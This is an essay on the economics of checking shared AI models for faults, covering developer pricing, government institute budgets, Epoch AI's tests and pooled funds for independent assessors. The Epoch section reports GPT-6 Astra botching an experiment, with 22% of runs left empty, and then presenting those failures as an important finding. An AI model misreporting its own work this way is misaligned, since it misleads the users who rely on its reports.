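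Access may improve. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of frontier AI companies have recently committed to hosting evaluators internally. These evaluators would have much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees, so they could study how a developer uses its own models as well as what the models can do. One design question the paper examines is disclosure, which matters to other users because a finding that stays inside the company helps them only if the developer acts on it.

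### What a developer can recover through its prices

A developer loses money when faults drive customers away or lead to lawsuits. It can also profit from preventing faults that would affect other people, because it can charge customers more for a more reliable model.

Suppose the large actor in the example is the developer. It bears 25% of the harm itself and recovers a fraction *r* of the benefit that its checking brings to everyone else. When it decides whether to buy another hour, it counts its own share plus the part it can recover:

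effective stake share = F + r × (1 − F)

If *r* is 0.5, the effective share is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 62.5%. The table applies this to the exponential curve.

| Share of others' benefit recovered | Effective stake share | Hours of checking | Shortfall in hours | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4,828 | 1,386 | $800,000 |
| 10% | 32.5% | 5,091 | 1,124 | $615,000 |
| 25% | 43.8% | 5,388 | 827 | $457,000 |
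| 50% | 62.5% | 5,745 | 470 | $320,000 |
| All | 100% | 6,215 | 0 | $200,000 |

A developer that recovered the full value of its checking through the prices it charged would check as much as is best for the whole group, without any agreement among its customers. Commercial AI models have this advantage over OpenSSL and NATO. OpenSSL's maintainers gave their software away, and the United States can't charge Danish residents for defending them.

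A developer will recover only part of the benefit of better checking. For example, a model might have 100 hospital customers who would each pay $50 a month more for better checking, and 900 students who would each pay $2 more. The extra checking would be worth $6,800 a month in total. If the developer charges everyone the same price and wants to keep the students, it can add only $2, which brings in $2,000, or 29% of the benefit. Charging hospitals and students separately would recover more. People who use a free version pay nothing, so the developer can't recover the benefit to them through a higher price, though a more reliable service may still attract more of them, and some may later subscribe.

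### Whether buyers can recognise a well-checked model

None of this works unless buyers can tell which model has been checked more. Suppose one developer does 1,000 more hours of checking than its rival, but the two models look the same to customers. The models will sell for the same price, and *r* will be zero however much customers would have valued the extra checking.

Published test scores are an unreliable guide. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, looked at eight benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. It verified one, judged three to be flawed and found too little information to decide on the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Even a sound benchmark stops being useful to buyers once every model does well on it. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if everyone scores 95%, the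 companies may be training their models on the test.

Models with high benchmark scores can also disappoint in use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. The failures could reflect limited ability rather than a lack of checking, but a customer who looked only at the index would not have known about them.

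Outside testing can therefore be useful even if it finds nothing the developer would have missed. Suppose an outside group publishes a comparison that buyers trust, and this lets the developer recover 25% of the benefit to others instead of none. The developer would then do 560 more hours of checking, at a cost of $112,000, and users would suffer $343,000 less harm. The comparison would be worth paying for if it cost less than the difference, $231,000 a year. If the group instead ran 560 hours of the developer's usual tests, the developer would do 560 fewer hours itself.

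Developers seem to see some commercial value in outside confirmation. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, writes that third-party assessments may help to build confidence in safety claims. But developers may concentrate on what comparisons measure and neglect faults that buyers can't see. Comparisons can also reward the wrong things. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming findings about what a model can do attract press coverage and make the product look powerful, so developers have reason to promote them. Findings about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use get less attention, although a hospital choosing a model would probably care more about them.

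### Government institutes

The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release and works with companies to make them safer. In October 2025, the ministry that runs it put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). A year later the government announced another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is twice the planned annual budget, but the effect on yearly spending depends on how long the money has to last. The announcement followed security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing, much as funding for OpenSSL followed the Heartbleed bug.

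The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives CAISI's budget as $11.0 million and reports a request to raise it to $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027. Congress was still considering the request in June. However, a letter to congressional budget committees, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), mentions an allocation of $10 million, and the think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million.

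Britain's £60 million is about $80 million at the exchange rate used in October's announcement, so Britain planned to spend about seven times as much on its institute as the United States spent on CAISI, with an economy roughly an eighth of the size. Olson's theory predicts the reverse if a country's stake depends on its size. The gap might shrink if the comparison included everything each government spends on checking AI, since other American agencies may test models too and NIST has $55 million for AI research and measurement as a whole, though that is still less than the British institute's budget.

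One explanation is that the two governments want different things. UK AISI describes its purpose as understanding the risks of advanced AI so that governments can keep the public safe. The American request also covers protecting the public from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological threats, but it first lists innovation, the spread of American AI abroad and dominance over foreign competitors, and it includes money to analyse Chinese models. Another explanation is that Britain has few frontier developers of its own, so it can't rely on companies within its jurisdiction to check models. American officials might reasonably expect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to do much of the checking anyway, in which case the United States would have a large actor doing this work without the government having to pay for it.

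Both institutes have published reports on individual models, and the British one also publishes a wider survey of trends. According to UK AISI, independent evaluators can verify what companies claim about their models and give developers feedback that helps them improve safety. But these institutes mostly look for threats to national security or public safety. A bank that wants to know whether a model misstates interest rates will learn little from a test of whether the model can break into a computer network. Government spending therefore replaces little of the bank's own checking.

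Governments sometimes leave private donors to pay for checks on AI models. The European Union's AI Office has a very large stake in such checks because it enforces rules on AI for a market of about 450 million people. Yet Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force that tests models for the Office to see whether they manipulate people.

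Donors have no obvious place in Olson's theory. A foundation may use AI models very little but still care about harm to strangers. If it counted a dollar of harm to other people as a 30-cent loss of its own, its effective stake share would be 30%, slightly larger than the large actor's in the example.

### Large customers

A bank or hospital group that depends heavily on one model could in principle be the large actor. It knows its own uses better than the developer does, and it may lose a great deal if the model fails at them. But its stake would have to be larger than the developer's effective stake. If the developer recovers a quarter of the benefit to others, the customer would have to bear more than 43.8% of all the harm, which no single customer of a model with thousands of business users is likely to do.

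A large customer also has less reason to publish its test results, and may even gain an advantage if competitors don't have them. Leicht observes that companies willingly buy *assurance services*, which test for a narrow range of capabilities and risks close to their commercial interests, while broader safety evaluations rely on grants and government support. This is to be expected if customers pay mainly for results they can use themselves. The market for testing could grow quickly without adding much to what users collectively know about a shared model.

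A customer might still publish a fault it finds to press the developer for a repair. A private workaround avoids only that fault, but a repair could also save the customer the work of finding similar ones.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI uses AI models in its research and has tested whether they could take over some of its staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 of its normal work tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to human colleagues. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

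That score is worse than it may sound, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A user who read only the finished report might have believed it.

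Epoch itself benefited from the exercise. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Other users got the published results for free. They learned, for instance, that the models did better at clearly defined work such as data analysis than at work that requires judgement.

In November Hong reported on a second round with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model met Epoch's standard. Findings about a model lose value when its developer replaces it, so users have to pay for checking repeatedly. In the 76-user example, by contrast, an hour of checking protects users for the whole year.

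Epoch differs from a typical small user because its main business is publishing research on AI. Testing models is therefore part of its work, whereas it would distract a law firm. Epoch has also worked for the companies whose models it tests, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Coefficient Giving has supplied 96% of the money from grants whose size is listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*, or about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Epoch's donors fit Olson's pattern, because one of them pays for nearly all of a service that anyone can use.

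### What small users do

The theory predicts that ordinary small users will check mainly their own uses. Some may be unable to do even that. Rural American hospitals, for instance, evaluate predictive models less often than well-resourced hospitals do, perhaps because they lack money and specialists.

Some governments are in the same position. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined organisations that evaluate AI in Africa. Sunbird and Lelapa, two African AI organisations, have shown that individual projects can produce high-quality evaluations. But project funding runs out, and someone has to follow each model through its updates and learn how people use it locally. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but apparently no dedicated computing power. Tests that developers and institutes run in Britain or America can reveal some faults that affect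 Kenyan users, but may miss those that appear only in Kenyan languages or clinics.

An organisation that neither tests a model nor reads other people's results benefits from their checks only when the developer fixes the model. Until then, it has no protection from known faults. Miriam Vogel, who heads the non-profit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it. Those people rarely choose the model, so their safety depends on whether the company that chose it tested it or read other people's results.

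A useful survey of how companies test AI models before adopting them would ask how many hours each company spent, whether it tested its own uses or the model in general, and whether it published anything. Asking only whether a company tests models would reveal little, because one company might answer yes after trying a few questions in a demonstration and another after a month of trials on its own records. The survey would also need to ask whether the company relied on other people's results and whether it would have done more testing without them, since only the answer to that last question bears directly on crowding out.

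### What it would take to measure the shortfall

To calculate how far the checking of one model falls short, a researcher would need to know how many hours its developer and outsiders spend on checking, what those hours cost, and how much each hour reduces harm. The developer's spending matters most because developers run most of the evaluations in system cards. The researcher would also need to estimate the total harm that undiscovered faults do to users, since that determines how much checking is worth paying for.

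The developer's effective stake share would help explain the gap, but it is hard to observe. Researchers could estimate it from how prices or sales change when an outside group publishes good or bad results about a model. If customers barely react, the developer recovers little of the benefit to others. Knowing how much outsiders' tests overlap with the developer's own would also help, because two groups that test the same virology questions don't do twice as much checking as one.

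Without these numbers, the range of possible shortfalls is too wide to be useful. Suppose the developer's effective stake share is between 10% and 60%, and the remaining loss falls as T^(−a) with *a* between 0 and 1. The developer would then do between 10% and 77% of the optimal hours. This range is not an estimate of the actual shortfall, because the stake shares are assumed rather than measured at any company.

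IFP estimates that CAISI, one small part of the system, would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the relevant tasks in the government's AI Action Plan. CAISI's present budget is 13% to 18% of that, depending on whether one uses NIST's figure or IFP's. But the plan's tasks, like NATO's spending targets, reflect what officials decided to ask for. The plan might omit worthwhile checks or include some that cost more than they save.

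### A pooled fund for independent checks

Developers could pay outside assessors without choosing them. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. They worry that an assessor who depends on one company for contracts may hesitate to criticise it. They cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. Assessors who work with a single company would also have to move on after a set period.

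Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie calculate that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, because capital spending at the top companies ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. Two companies contributing about $50 million each would together provide more than the British institute's planned annual budget.

These payments would rise with a company's investment but not with the amount of checking it does. A company would owe $500,000 more if it built another $1 billion of data centres, but doubling its own testing would change neither what it owed nor the cost of its next hour of testing. Because the payments are flat in the sense used earlier, the company could cut its own checking wherever the fund's assessors did the same work. Whether $10 million to $50 million is enough to raise the total amount of checking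 anyway depends on how much each company already spends on it.

The fund could also raise the total by paying for what developers' own testing can't provide. A developer can't make its results independent by spending more, and buyers may trust an assessor the developer did not choose. If the fund published comparable results for different models, developers could recover more of the benefit of checking through their prices, which would give them a reason to check more.

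*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in more detail. A separately governed administrator would collect the money and pay evaluators when they reach agreed milestones. It would not see their findings, because knowing them might threaten its impartiality. Companies that build products on other people's models would receive the findings relevant to their own use. Evaluators would be paid more for completing more work, but a developer would still pay the full price for each extra hour of its own checking.

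A fund could instead encourage developers to buy more checking by matching their payments. Each developer would decide how many extra hours to order, and the fund would pay part of the cost and choose the assessor. Ideally, customers or taxpayers would provide the fund's share, since they benefit from the checks. If rival developers provided it, they would be paying to improve a competitor's product. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public money on other grounds, proposing that governments fund evaluation as they fund other scientific measurement, with legal protection from the companies whose models it covers.

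Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that insurers could charge lower premiums to developers that submit to credible outside assessments, which would give them a reason to want thorough and frequent ones. But an insurer must be able to estimate the risk it is covering, and a single fault in a shared model could bring claims from customers worldwide at once. Koivula and Tlaie therefore think insurance would need strong liability laws, so that developers know which harms they would have to pay for.
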